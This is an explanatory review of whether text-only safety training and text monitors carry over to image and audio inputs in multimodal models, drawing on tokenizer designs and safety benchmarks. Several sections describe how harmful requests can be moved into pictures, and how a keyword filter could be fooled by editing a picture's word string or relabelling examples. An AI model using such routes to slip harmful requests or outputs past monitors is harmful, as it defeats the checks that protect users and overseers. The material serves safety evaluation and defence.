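# Whether text-based safety training and monitoring carry over to image and audio tokens in multimodal models

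## How pictures and sound become tokens, and what text-based safety covers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it first on a very large amount of writing, then on examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Many models now also accept pictures and sound, and some produce them. Each kind of data (text, image or audio) is a modality, and a model that handles more than one is multimodal. Developers designed most safety training and automated review for text. Whether these methods carry over, meaning that they still work to some measured degree on pictures or sound, depends partly on how those inputs enter the model.

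### Predicting the next token

A language model works through a sequence of tokens. In text a token is a word or a piece of one, and each has a number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks one entry, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

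P(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) = P(u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁) × … × P(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that came next in the training data.

The numbers in this procedure don't have to stand for words. In *Neural audio codecs*, an explainer from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, Volhejn (2025) describes rounding every sample in a set of speech recordings to one of 256 levels, treating the levels as tokens and training a small language model on them. The model's output was babble. The recordings had 16,000 samples a second and the model could look back over 2,048 tokens, or 128 milliseconds, which is shorter than a word. Pictures raise the same difficulty, since a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels holds 786,432 values. Sound and pictures both need compressing before a language model can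 do much with them.

### Vector quantization

The usual method goes back to *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, a 2017 DeepMind paper by van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu. For a picture, the method has three steps.

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the picture into a small grid of vectors (lists of numbers).
2. A quantizer compares each vector z with a codebook, a list of K vectors e₁, …, e_K that stays fixed after training, and picks the nearest entry: k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖. The index k is the token.
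3. A decoder looks up the codebook vectors for those indices and rebuilds the picture from them.

The encoder, decoder and codebook are trained together, mainly to make the rebuilt picture match the original. Picking the nearest codebook entry is an abrupt switch, so it gives the encoder no usable signal about which way to change. Van den Oord and colleagues solved this by copying the signal from the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output. Another term in the training objective pulls codebook entries towards the encoder's vectors, and a third keeps those vectors close to the entries they are matched to.

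In one example, a 128 × 128 pixel picture became a 32 × 32 grid of codes from a codebook of 512 entries. Each code takes 9 bits, so the encoded picture needed about 1/42 as many bits as the original, and the rebuilt version looked only slightly blurrier.

The loss can be large enough to erase the difference between two objects. In Volhejn's toy version, which used pictures of clothing, the encoder placed two different garments near the same codebook entry, and the decoder returned the same image for both. A language model that reads these tokens cannot recover the difference. The codes also have meaning only with their own encoder and decoder. Entry 417 of an image codebook doesn't correspond to a string of text, and entry 417 in another tokenizer's codebook will stand for something else.

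### One picture and one second of speech

Chameleon, a model that Meta introduced in 2024, uses this method for images. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later design based on Chameleon, reports that a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Each token takes 13 bits, so the whole image takes 13,312 bits, compared with about 6.3 million for the raw pixels. The 8,192 image codes make up one-eighth of the model's vocabulary of 65,536. To illustrate an answer, Chameleon keeps predicting tokens from that vocabulary, and the decoder turns the image tokens into pixels.

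Sound also needs residual vector quantization, which replaces one very large codebook with a stack of small ones. *SoundStream* (2021), an early neural audio codec (an encoder and decoder pair for sound), gives an example with 75 frames a second and 80 bits per frame, where a single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries. With residual vector quantization, the first codebook gives a rough match to the frame, the second encodes the remaining error, and each later codebook encodes the error still left. Two codebooks of 1,024 entries each allow about a million combinations.

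The number of tokens per second is therefore the frame rate times the number of codebooks. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, a spoken-dialogue model from Kyutai, used a codec called Mimi with 12.5 frames a second and 8 codebooks:

12.5 × 8 = 100 tokens per second

Each Mimi codebook has 2,048 entries, so each token carries 11 bits. By the standard formula in *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026), the stream carries 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits a second. Mimi produces 100 tokens a second, or 30,000 in five minutes, while a transcript of English speech takes 3 or 4 text tokens a second. Other codecs use more tokens. *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling* (2026) describes EnCodec as running at 75 frames a second with up to 32 codebooks, which makes up to 2,400 tokens a second.

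Much of that extra information beyond the transcript is voice, tone, timing and background noise. Kyutai trained Mimi's first codebook to match the output of a separate speech model, so that it would hold mostly what the speaker says. Volhejn checked this by keeping the first codebook's tokens from a recording and letting a language model fill in the others. The voice changed completely, but the words stayed the same. This result depends on how Kyutai trained Mimi. *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling* warns that stacking codebooks guarantees only that later ones refine earlier ones, not that meaning comes first. Anyone hoping to check speech from a single codebook would have to test whether that works for each codec.

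### Three ways to connect a picture to a language model

A developer can freeze the language model's weights and translate the picture into tokens the model already has. *SPAE* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) does this with a codebook made of words from the model's vocabulary.

An adapter-based model uses continuous vectors instead of a codebook. An image or audio encoder produces the vectors, and a small trained network called a connector converts them into a form the text backbone can process. The text backbone is the underlying language model, which was first trained on text. The converted vectors enter its input sequence where the vectors for words would go. Because a continuous vector can take any value, there is no list of possible inputs to inspect. Many papers still call these vectors "visual tokens" or "soft tokens".

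This route "remains the dominant paradigm" for understanding images, according to the survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which places Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 in this group. It dominates because continuous vectors preserve more detail than discrete codes. *MANZANO* (2025) found that discrete codes did worse on understanding tasks, and reports that continuous vectors help mainly with images full of text, such as documents and charts. A photo of a written request is also this kind of image.

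In a third design, used by Chameleon and Emu3, developers train one network from the start on mixed sequences of words and picture codes from a shared vocabulary. It is doubtful that sharing a vocabulary makes the model treat picture codes just as it treats words, so text-based safety may not carry over to images. Lin and colleagues found it efficient to give text and image tokens separate groups of sub-networks within a Chameleon-style model, reasoning that the two carry information at different densities.

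Many systems fall in between. *MoETok* (2026) added picture codes to the vocabulary of an existing language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and trained it further. Moshi is built on a text model called Helium. *MANZANO* reads pictures as continuous vectors and generates them as discrete codes. *From Tokens to Trajectories* (2026) describes the field as moving rapidly from shared discrete codes to continuous representations, but An and colleagues list several fully discrete models from April 2026, including LongCat-Next.

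The common label "unified multimodal model" also covers more than one design, since it applies to any model or system that both understands and generates more than one modality. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts these systems into types. In one type, the language model only passes its internal vectors to a separate diffusion model, which produces the picture by refining noise step by step.

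Much of the published safety evidence comes from adapter-based models. In March 2026, *UniSAFE* (2026) reported that there was still no benchmark for the particular safety problems of unified models. A refusal rate measured on an adapter-based model is weak evidence about Chameleon, and vice versa, so safety results should be reported with the design that was tested.

### What safety training changes

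Text-based safety training uses written examples to teach a model to refuse or answer safely. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) lists the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair a harmful request with a written refusal and raise the probability of the refusal's tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a scoring model on those comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization omits the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

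Each method changes weights in response to words. After the typed sentence "how do I forge a prescription", a refusal becomes the likely continuation. A photograph of that sentence may or may not bring the network into a similar internal state, and text-only training contains no example that would correct it if it did not. (Researchers study that state through refusal directions, the directions in a model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ.)

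An image's vectors pass through the backbone that text training modifies, and some refusals survive when a harmful request comes with an image. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) therefore goes too far, as a general rule, in claiming that safety learned from text stays inactive against image attacks because text training leaves the visual pathway unchanged. *MMAligner* (2026) gave four open models the same harmful requests as text alone and as text with an image, keeping the meaning the same. The average refusal rate fell by 31.61 percentage points, from about 57.5% to 25.9%. LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, two adapter-based models, dropped below 5%, while the other two still refused about half the time. Because the models were tested after their training was complete, the comparison cannot show which part of that training produced the remaining refusals. *Safety Geometry Collapse* attributes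 part of the wider problem to a shortage of good multimodal safety data, which would make the gap at least partly repairable.

Many studies report an attack success rate in place of a refusal rate. It is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful result:

attack success rate = harmful results ÷ harmful requests tested

The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests as pictures. The model refuses 120, misreads 50 and answers them harmlessly, and complies with 30. The refusal rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 15%. A model can therefore look safe by its attack success rate just because it reads images poorly. That rate also depends on the requests chosen and on who or what judges the results, so comparing modalities within one study is more informative than comparing results across studies.

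### What a text monitor can read

A monitor is a separate classifier or model that checks inputs, outputs or reasoning and can flag or block them. A refusal is model-level if the model itself declines, and system-level if a surrounding filter stops the request or the result. The two can look identical from outside the system, and a test of a commercial product may well measure both at once.

A text monitor takes words as input. If a developer passed it a Chameleon picture, it would receive 1,024 index numbers that correspond to nothing in its training. An adapter-based model doesn't even have a sequence of codes to pass on. The developer can caption the picture or transcribe the sound first, or build a monitor with its own image or audio encoder.

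Converting images and audio to text takes little compute and works reasonably well for spoken or printed words, but it loses everything else. Défossez and colleagues built Moshi partly because emotion and non-speech sounds are lost when a system turns speech into text. Moshi predicts a text version of its own speech just ahead of the sound, but it doesn't transcribe the user's. A text monitor attached to Moshi could therefore check only Moshi's words, not its tone or anything the user says.

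There is some encouraging evidence for monitors with their own encoders. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a monitor for text, images, video and audio. Its developers trained it on safety data from three of these and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. The average F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, was 79.4 on the modality left out and 81.8 on those used in training. This is limited evidence for transfer from text alone, because the training used three kinds of safety data and the underlying model must already have been able to process the missing modality, which an ordinary text classifier cannot do. Audio scores were low, at about 65, whether or not audio was in the training data.

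### Four separate questions

Safety training and monitoring can each fail on a model's inputs or on its outputs. Knowing whether one of these four failures occurs is of little help in predicting the others.

- Does safety training on text hold when the request is not text? A user photographs a handwritten note asking how to get past a neighbour's door lock, and types only "please answer this".
- Does it hold when the answer is not text? A user asks for a picture of a completed prescription bearing a real doctor's name, from an assistant that would decline to write out the same wording.
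- Does a monitor catch a harmful request that is not text? A user types "where does she live?" under a photograph of a stranger.
- Does a monitor catch a harmful answer that is not text? A voice assistant reads out an ordinary sentence in an imitation of a real person's voice, and the transcript looks innocent.

The photograph of the stranger fits a pattern that *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes, in which harmless words become an unsafe request when combined with a picture. A filter that reads only the words can let such a request through even if it works perfectly.

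Not every question applies to every system. A model that accepts pictures but writes only text cannot answer with a harmful picture. If a separate diffusion model generates the pictures, the language model can refuse a request before passing it on. After that, only the diffusion model's own safety training, if it has any, or a monitor that can examine the finished image can stop a harmful picture. Reasoning steps count as output here because the model produces them, even if the user never sees them.

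## SPAE: a frozen language model that reads and draws images as words

A text filter can do little with a picture that reaches the model as continuous vectors or as codes that match no word. The Semantic Pyramid AutoEncoder (SPAE), which researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University published in 2023, instead turns a picture into words from the vocabulary of a language model trained only on text. Yu and colleagues put these words into an ordinary prompt without changing the model's weights. From examples in the prompt, the model could classify photographs and, within narrow limits, produce pictures.

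This design looks like the best case for text-based safety. Any safety training the model has stays intact because its weights are frozen, and everything that enters or leaves the model is text. How much that helps depends on which words the tokenizer picks.

### A pyramid of words

SPAE's codebook is a fixed list of word vectors from a language model, so it isn't learned in training. For PaLM 2, a Google model, Yu and colleagues used the 65,000 most frequent word pieces and their vectors from the model's input layer. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they used 99,000 word pieces, with vectors from a separate OpenAI embedding model. Only the tokenizer needs these vectors. The language model receives and returns ordinary text through its usual interface.

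The encoder turns a 128 × 128 pixel picture into a 16 × 16 grid of vectors. The quantizer then converts the grid into six layers of words, which hold 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 256 words, or 597 in all. The upper layers are meant to name what the picture shows, and the lower ones to supply the detail the decoder needs to rebuild it. When a task needs few words, a developer can give the language model only the upper layers.

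The first four layers sample the grid at different spacings, and by the paper's placement formula no cell gets a word from more than one of them. The last two layers cover every cell. So 85 cells get three words and the other 171 get two:

85 × 3 + 171 × 2 = 597

### Streaming average quantization

When a cell has several words, SPAE averages their vectors. Let z be the encoder's vector for the cell and e₁, e₂, … the vectors of the words picked so far. For the n-th pick, the quantizer looks for the word whose vector is nearest to

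zₙ = z + (z − e₁) + (z − e₂) + … + (z − eₙ₋₁)

and the decoder receives the average (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n. Each earlier miss shifts the next target in the opposite direction, so that the errors tend to cancel.

One dimension is enough to show this. Suppose the value is 0.62 and the codebook holds only 0, 0.5 and 1.

1. The first target is 0.62, and the nearest code is 0.5.
2. The miss was 0.12, so the next target is 0.74. The code 0.5 is 0.24 away and the code 1 is 0.26 away, so the pick is 0.5 again.
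3. The next target is 0.86, and the nearest code is 1.

The average of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 is 0.667, which is 0.047 from the true value, while the best single code is 0.12 away. Yu and colleagues also trained a version with eight layers, which allows more picks. A fourth pick here would be 0.5, bringing the average to 0.625.

Residual quantization, the method that audio codecs use, would stop improving after the first pick in this example. The remaining 0.12 is closest to the code 0, so every later pick would also be 0. Codecs avoid this problem because their developers train codebooks to fit the small remainders, whereas the sizes of word vectors are already fixed in the language model. Averaging also produced better pictures in a test with two layers of 256 words each, with an FID of 5.08 compared with 6.05 for residual quantization. FID measures how much rebuilt pictures differ statistically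 from real ones, so lower is better.

### Training for meaning and for appearance

A fixed vocabulary doesn't make the chosen words relevant. SPAE gets relevance from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. For each training picture I, Yu and colleagues used CLIP to score every word k in the codebook, then rescaled the raw scores s′ to run from 0 to 1:

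s(I, k) = (s′(I, k) − min s′) / (max s′ − min s′)

Words above a threshold form a pool of acceptable choices for a layer. The threshold is 0.98 for the first layer, then 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The semantic loss draws a word c from the pool and pulls the cell's current target towards it:

L_semantic = −log [ exp(−‖zₙ − e(c)‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖zₙ − e(k)‖²) ]

The loss is small when zₙ lies much closer to the vector for c than to the vectors for other words. The sixth layer has no threshold and no semantic loss, so nothing in training pushes its 256 words to describe the picture.

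The appearance loss compares the original picture I with the rebuilt picture Î:

L_appearance = ‖I − Î‖² + 0.33 Σₗ ‖Z − Ẑₗ‖² + 0.1 L_GAN + 0.1 L_perceptual + 0.0001 L_LeCAM

Here Z is the encoder's grid and Ẑₗ is the grid of averages after l layers, so the second term keeps the encoder close to vectors that words can express. L_GAN comes from another network that learns to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones. L_perceptual compares the two pictures inside a trained image network, and L_LeCAM steadies the training. The total is

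L = L_appearance + w × L_semantic, with w = L_appearance / L_semantic

Training recalculates w at each step and treats it as a constant, which stops either goal from swamping the other.

The semantic loss matters more than the shared vocabulary. In a five-way classification test with one example per class, a tokenizer that used the language model's words without that loss reached 19.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Adding the loss to the same design raised accuracy to 46.2%, and SPAE with 21 words reached 65.1%. For a picture of an espresso machine, SPAE's upper layers included "presso", "blender", "Thermo" and "stove", along with the Dutch and Danish words for coffee.

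SPAE uses CLIP only during training. The quantizer picks the nearest word, so an unrelated word can still appear in any layer, including the first.

### Reading pictures from examples

Yu and colleagues tested the model by in-context learning, in which the prompt contains solved examples and the weights stay fixed. In two-way mini-ImageNet, a photo-classification test, the prompt might contain one string of words labelled "lion", another labelled "vase", and a third with no label, which the model has to supply.

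Yu and colleagues report that SPAE averaged 79.03% with PaLM 2 and 21 words per picture, compared with 53.97% for LQAE and 51.3% for Frozen. *Language Quantized AutoEncoders* (Liu, Yan and Abbeel, 2023) introduced LQAE, a word-based tokenizer. Frozen is a 2021 method that feeds continuous image vectors into a fixed language model.

The two lower figures are close to chance partly because each is an average of seven settings, one of which gives the model no list of names to choose from. All three methods did badly in that setting, with SPAE scoring 27.9%, LQAE 1.5% and Frozen 1.7%. Over the other six, SPAE averaged 87.6%, LQAE 62.7% and Frozen 59.6%. Some of SPAE's lead comes from using PaLM 2. On GPT-3.5, the model behind LQAE's results, SPAE scored 69.51% with five words per picture, where LQAE used 256. When Yu and colleagues removed the 20 test classes from the tokenizer's training pictures,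 SPAE's average fell from 79.03% to 74.98%, which is the fairer figure for unfamiliar objects.

More words do not always help the model. The table shows SPAE's two-way accuracy with PaLM 2 and the average CLIP score between the words and the picture.

| Layers used | Words | Threshold for the last layer added | CLIP score | Two-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.1879 | 70.31% |
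| 2 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.1868 | 77.74% |
| 3 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.1815 | 79.03% |
| 4 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.1711 | 76.76% |
| 5 | 341 | 0.80 | 0.1604 | 71.51% |
| 6 | 597 | none | 0.1577 | 59.19% |

The tokenizer without a semantic loss had a CLIP score of 0.1464. The full string's score is closer to that than to the score of the single word at the top.

Sorting photographs is an easy task, though, and 21 words leave out much of an image's detail. The model began to produce reasonable captions only when given 85 words per image, and it sometimes needed all 597 for complex scenes. On a benchmark of questions about pictures, SPAE scored at most 15.9%, still better than Frozen's 10.5%.

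### Drawing, mostly by repair

The language model produces a picture by writing words that SPAE's decoder turns into pixels. The clearest demonstration used handwritten digits of 32 × 32 pixels, which a smaller version of SPAE encodes in 37 words. Yu and colleagues put 50 labelled digits in the prompt and asked PaLM 2 for "an image of 1+7". It wrote words that decoded to an 8 that differed from every example in the prompt.

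Photographs take up too much of the prompt for this to work. A context window of 8,000 tokens holds fewer than a dozen pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, and the model has never learned what the strings of words that encode them look like. So Yu and colleagues had it repair pictures instead, by filling in a missing region, sharpening a blurred picture or undoing a rotation. The prompt held ten pairs of example pictures in which they had replaced between 23% and 50% of the words with random ones. The examples included damaged versions of the target picture, so most of the content was already in the prompt.

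Even then, the model couldn't write the answer all at once. Yu and colleagues prompted it for a few words at a time, adding each batch to the next prompt until the first five layers were complete, and then had it fill in the sixth. The appendix also shows some 256 × 256 pixel images from a task in which the model supplies the missing middle of a series of altered images. Yu and colleagues concede that the model's images have far lower resolution, quality and variety than those from models trained to draw.

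Because of these limits, a user couldn't type "draw a completed prescription" and expect SPAE and PaLM 2 to produce one. To get a harmful photograph from this system, the user would have had to supply most of the image.

### LQAE, the V2L Tokenizer and LLM-Codec

LQAE represents each picture as 256 word pieces from the vocabulary of RoBERTa, an earlier text model. During training, it hides about half of these pieces, uses RoBERTa with fixed weights to fill them in, and rebuilds the picture from the result. This method needs no captions, but nothing in the training requires the words to match what the picture shows. Liu and colleagues point out that a picture of a dog could come out as text about something unrelated, such as rivers.

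GPT-3.5 could use LQAE's strings even though people cannot interpret them. With three examples per class, it chose the correct class 68.2% of the time. The order and pattern of the words carried the information, since accuracy fell to 3.24% when Liu and colleagues took codes from an ordinary image tokenizer and assigned them to RoBERTa's words.

*Beyond Text* (Zhu, Wei and Lu, 2024) instead made the words easier to read. Its V2L Tokenizer handles recognition and reconstruction separately. For recognition, it compares CLIP's vector for the whole picture with a list of 11,908 words and short phrases and takes the 5 or 21 nearest. For reconstruction, it assigns one of the 32,000 word pieces in the vocabulary of Meta's LLaMA 2 to each cell of a 16 × 16 grid.

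With 21 entries per picture, the V2L Tokenizer's average CLIP score was 0.2427, against 0.1815 for SPAE. Its two-way accuracy with the largest LLaMA 2 model was 86.7% when the list included phrases and 75.8% when it had only single word pieces. But the tokenizer was trained with no semantic loss on the 256 words it uses for reconstruction, so a developer who used it for drawing would again have words trained only to rebuild pixels.

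*UniAudio 1.5* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) combines LLM-Codec, the audio counterpart of SPAE, with an unmodified LLaMA 2 model of 7 billion parameters. LLM-Codec turns one second of sound into 57 tokens in three layers of about 8, 16 and 33. The first layer uses 3,248 entries based on a list of common English words, and the other two use the whole LLaMA 2 vocabulary.

During training, a loss pulls the average of the first layer's vectors towards a vector for the transcript, or for a caption if the recording isn't speech. Matching an average doesn't require the words to appear in order, or to be the words the speaker used. In the published examples, similar sounds produce similar patterns of repeated words, and some of those words are Chinese although the training data was English.

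The model was weak at recognizing sounds. Using the first layer alone, it scored 53% to 59% when choosing between two emotions in speech that were both named in the prompt, compared with 44% for random guessing. It did somewhat better when choosing between two sound events, at 57% to 73%. To test speech output, Yang and colleagues gave the model spoken examples of a few digits and asked it to answer 20 simple questions, such as 1+1, with a spoken digit. It got 70% right. They say that more complex speech is still hard for the model, and that in-context learning is very limited for a kind of data that wasn't in its training.

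### What replaced frozen models

Later work changed the language model's weights, stopped using real words to represent images, or did both. Zhu and colleagues had already adjusted a LLaMA 2 model's weights for one of their tasks, which was to restore pictures with 30% of the local tokens hidden.

Like SPAE, *V2Flow* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) links pictures to a language model's vocabulary, but its image tokens are not words that a text filter could read. Its tokenizer expresses each piece of a picture as a weighted mixture of all the word vectors, then matches the mixture to one of 16,384 visual codes learned in training. These codes lie near word vectors, but the developer adds them to the vocabulary as new entries. After training on about 6 million pairs of pictures and text, LLaMA 2 7B could draw 512 × 512 pixel pictures from written descriptions.

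*V2Flow* places itself among models such as Chameleon, Janus and Transfusion, whose developers also train the main network on images. Adapter-based models became the usual choice for understanding images. SPAE had shown that a frozen model could do some of this work, but prompting with a few examples works much less well than training on millions.

The change also weakens the argument that safety training survives. Yang and colleagues argue against extending a model's vocabulary and retraining all its weights, partly because the model loses text knowledge. It could also lose its refusals, although neither they nor Zhang and colleagues measured this.

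### What reaches a text filter

None of these five papers tests whether a model refuses harmful requests in this form, or whether a filter catches them. Yu and colleagues come closest, noting that SPAE's tokens occasionally include slang or words with inappropriate connotations for the picture. They say developers would have to address this before using the method in practice. Any conclusion about filters is therefore an inference from how the tokenizers work.

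For a photograph of a weapon, SPAE's top 21 words, or the V2L Tokenizer's phrases, would probably name the object or something close to it, and a filter that looks for such words could flag the picture. A text filter couldn't do this with Chameleon's codes. But a filter usually has to assess a request, and a list of objects conveys little of what is being requested. "Knife", "kitchen" and "hand" fit a cooking lesson and a threat equally well. SPAE does produce some verbs, such as "pouring" and "spill" for the espresso machine, but not sentences showing who is doing what.

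Writing inside a picture is likely to be harder to filter. A photo of a handwritten note about a neighbour's lock would probably yield words for paper and handwriting, because the training rewards words that fit the picture as a whole. The filter would miss the request, but the language model probably would too, so the attack would fail because the model couldn't read the note.

A model can sometimes use text that a filter cannot read. In LQAE's tests, GPT-3.5 found patterns in strings that are meaningless to people, and a filter trained on ordinary language has no obvious way to find the same patterns. The examples in those tests came with plain labels such as "lion", which would help a filter, but a user who wanted to hide the subject could replace them with neutral labels.

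False alarms are the opposite problem. The sample strings that Liu and colleagues print for randomly chosen photographs include "bombs" and "cannabis". SPAE's last layer has no semantic guidance either, and its 256 words give a keyword filter many chances to go wrong. Suppose a blocklist covers 65 of the 65,000 word pieces, and the last layer's words were as good as random. The chance of at least one match in a picture would be

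1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 23%

SPAE's choices aren't random, so the real rate could be higher or lower. The filter could ignore the lower layers, but that would leave part of the model's output unchecked.

The top 21 words directly affect only 21 of the 256 cells, and the average in each of those cells also includes two words from the last two layers. Someone who could edit the string might replace all 21 with harmless words and change the decoded picture very little. A filter that read only the top of the pyramid would then approve the picture based on words that barely affect it. A filter that read the whole string would still be reading mostly words from the two layers with the weakest guidance or none, which supply 512 of the 597. For pictures that the model produces, decoding the string and checking the finished image is much safer than reading the words.

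### Safety training on unfamiliar strings

Freezing a model's weights preserves its safety training only if it had some. Yang and colleagues describe their LLaMA 2 simply as pre-trained, and Zhu and colleagues give only the sizes of theirs. Meta released LLaMA 2 both with and without alignment training, so anyone testing whether either system refuses harmful requests would first need to find out which version it used.

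Where a model has had safety training, the examples were sentences. A SPAE string is a list of word pieces in several languages, without grammar, and may not trigger a refusal. It seems reasonable to expect some carry-over from the first 21 words, which come from the upper layers, and little from the last 256. A word such as "rifle" in the upper layers activates at least part of what the model learned about rifles. Researchers could test this directly with little effort. They could take harmful requests that depend on a picture, describe the picture once in a sentence and once in a SPAE string, and compare the refusal rates, counting only pictures that the model can identify in both forms.

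Drawing is harder for safety training to cover, because the prompt doesn't reveal what the model is doing. Yu and colleagues' sample prompt tells the model to "learn a new language" and predict the next four tokens. The model writes four words at a time for the first five layers and 16 at a time for the sixth, so a complete picture takes 102 requests. Each request is for a short string of odd words, which no one would normally refuse to write.

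A refusal might not stop the process. The software splits whatever the model writes into tokens and tries again if every candidate answer has fewer than four. Under the procedure Yu and colleagues describe, "I can't help with that" could pass this check and go to the decoder as part of the picture, because the words of a refusal are mostly in the codebook. A developer would have to check the raw text for refusals before decoding it.

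## Text-only safety training tested on harmful image inputs

Adapter-based models allow a more direct test than SPAE does. Researchers have trained them on text alone to refuse harmful requests, then given them harmful requests that include pictures. Developers would like text-only training to be enough, because unsafe pictures with suitable questions and answers are harder to collect than unsafe sentences. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the text backbone and get little safety training on other types of input.

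*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that text-only safety training came within about one point of training on images and text together. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that text-only training worked well against written attacks but had limited effect when an attack used another modality. Both findings can be right, because the written questions in the tests behind the first result usually revealed the harm.

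### Nearly the same training, different tests

Both teams trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on text in almost the same way, using 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples from SafeRLHF, a collection of written questions and answers. For training on images and text, they used VLGuard, which has about 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples with pictures. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and Lu and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-7B for video. All of these models are adapter-based.

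Hu and colleagues' main results are safety rates on three tests, JailbreakV, SafeBench and VLSafe. The safety rate is the share of answers that a judge model classifies as safe. Supervised fine-tuning on text raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate from 51.1% to 95.8% on JailbreakV, from 50.6% to 96.4% on SafeBench and from 25.3% to 99.6% on VLSafe. The best method using images, direct preference optimization, scored 97.1%, 96.6% and 99.9% on the same tests. On the half of JailbreakV with disguised requests, text training scored 93.2%, compared with 66.1% for fine-tuning on VLGuard.

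The one-point gap is between models trained with different methods and different amounts of data, since the preference method used 30,000 examples. In a cleaner comparison, Hu and colleagues trained models on the same 30,000 examples with and without the pictures. Without the pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B did worse by about seven points on JailbreakV, six on SafeBench and two on VLSafe. On Qwen2-VL-7B, no score changed by as much as half a point. The one-point gap therefore slightly overstates how well text training works on the older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

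Lu and colleagues used MM-SafetyBench, which presents a harmful request in four ways. One version is text only. The other three move the harmful phrase into a picture that shows a generated scene, the printed phrase, or both, and the written question refers only to "the image". The table gives the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning; lower is better.

| Added training | Words only | Scene | Printed phrase | Scene and phrase |
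|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 30.2% | 27.3% | 62.8% |
| Text | 7.8% | 5.6% | 2.3% | 37.7% |
| Images and text (VLGuard) | 3.5% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 11.2% |
| SEA | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

Text training did about as well as VLGuard when the picture held only a scene or only a phrase. But when the picture combined the two, more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. Preference training on text was weaker against all three kinds of picture, where 17% to 53% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6.8% for text requests.

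### When the question gives the picture away

A user might attach a photograph of a signed prescription and type, "How do I forge a prescription like this one?" The request is just as harmful without the photograph, so a model that learned to refuse such sentences can refuse this one while ignoring the image.

If the user attaches the same photograph and types, "How do I make one of these at home?", the request is as harmful as before, but the words alone could be about a birthday cake. To refuse, the model has to recognize the prescription and work out what making one would mean, and text-only training contains no examples of this.

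Hu and colleagues call the first case visual leakage, because the picture's safety-related content has leaked into the text. Let J be a judge's verdict, T the text and I the image. An unsafe request has visual leakage if

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

Two judge models assessed four existing test sets with and without the pictures to measure how common this leakage is. GPT-4o judged the text alone unsafe in 93% of the unsafe picture-text pairs in SafeBench, 96% in JailbreakV, 92% in the picture section of HarmBench and 100% in VLSafe. For Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier from Meta, the figure was at least 97% in every set. But it later caught only 5% of unsafe answers to questions without leakage, so its verdicts may be similar with and without a picture because it makes little use of the picture. The GPT-4o figures are more trustworthy and also show that leakage was the norm.

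MM-SafetyBench has less of it, and Hu and colleagues also ran that test in an appendix. On pictures that combined a scene and a phrase, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers 52.9% of the time after text training and 90.9% after VLGuard. Lu and colleagues found the same ranking. The two papers agree less on the simpler pictures, where text training came close to VLGuard in one and was more than 20 points behind in the other. They also report very different scores for the model before added training, so their rankings are easier to compare than their percentages.

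The gap on MM-SafetyBench may have a second cause. Hu and colleagues point out that the benchmark's questions mostly follow a fixed pattern, "the image shows", which never occurs in SafeRLHF. A model might miss some of these requests because the wording is unfamiliar, and not just because the harm is in the picture.

### Text-only training without leakage

Hu and colleagues built VLSBench to remove the leakage. They had GPT-4o write harmful questions and descriptions of matching pictures, and had another model write questions for existing pictures. GPT-4o then rewrote each question until it looked harmless, and an image generator produced pictures from the descriptions. Automatic filtering and human review left 2,241 pairs. One pairs a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about getting "fast results with this equipment".

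GPT-4o judged the answers, and both refusals and adequate warnings counted as safe. The last column below shows how much of the improvement from VLGuard the text data achieved:

share of gain = (text score − original score) ÷ (VLGuard score − original score)

| Model | Original | Text | Images and text (VLGuard) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% | 50% |
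| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% | 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% | 83% |

Text-only training did worse than training with pictures on all three models. LLaVA-1.5-7B also scored higher when its preference data included pictures (27.0%) than when the same data was used without them (14.0%). Pictures in the training data help when the harm isn't apparent from the question.

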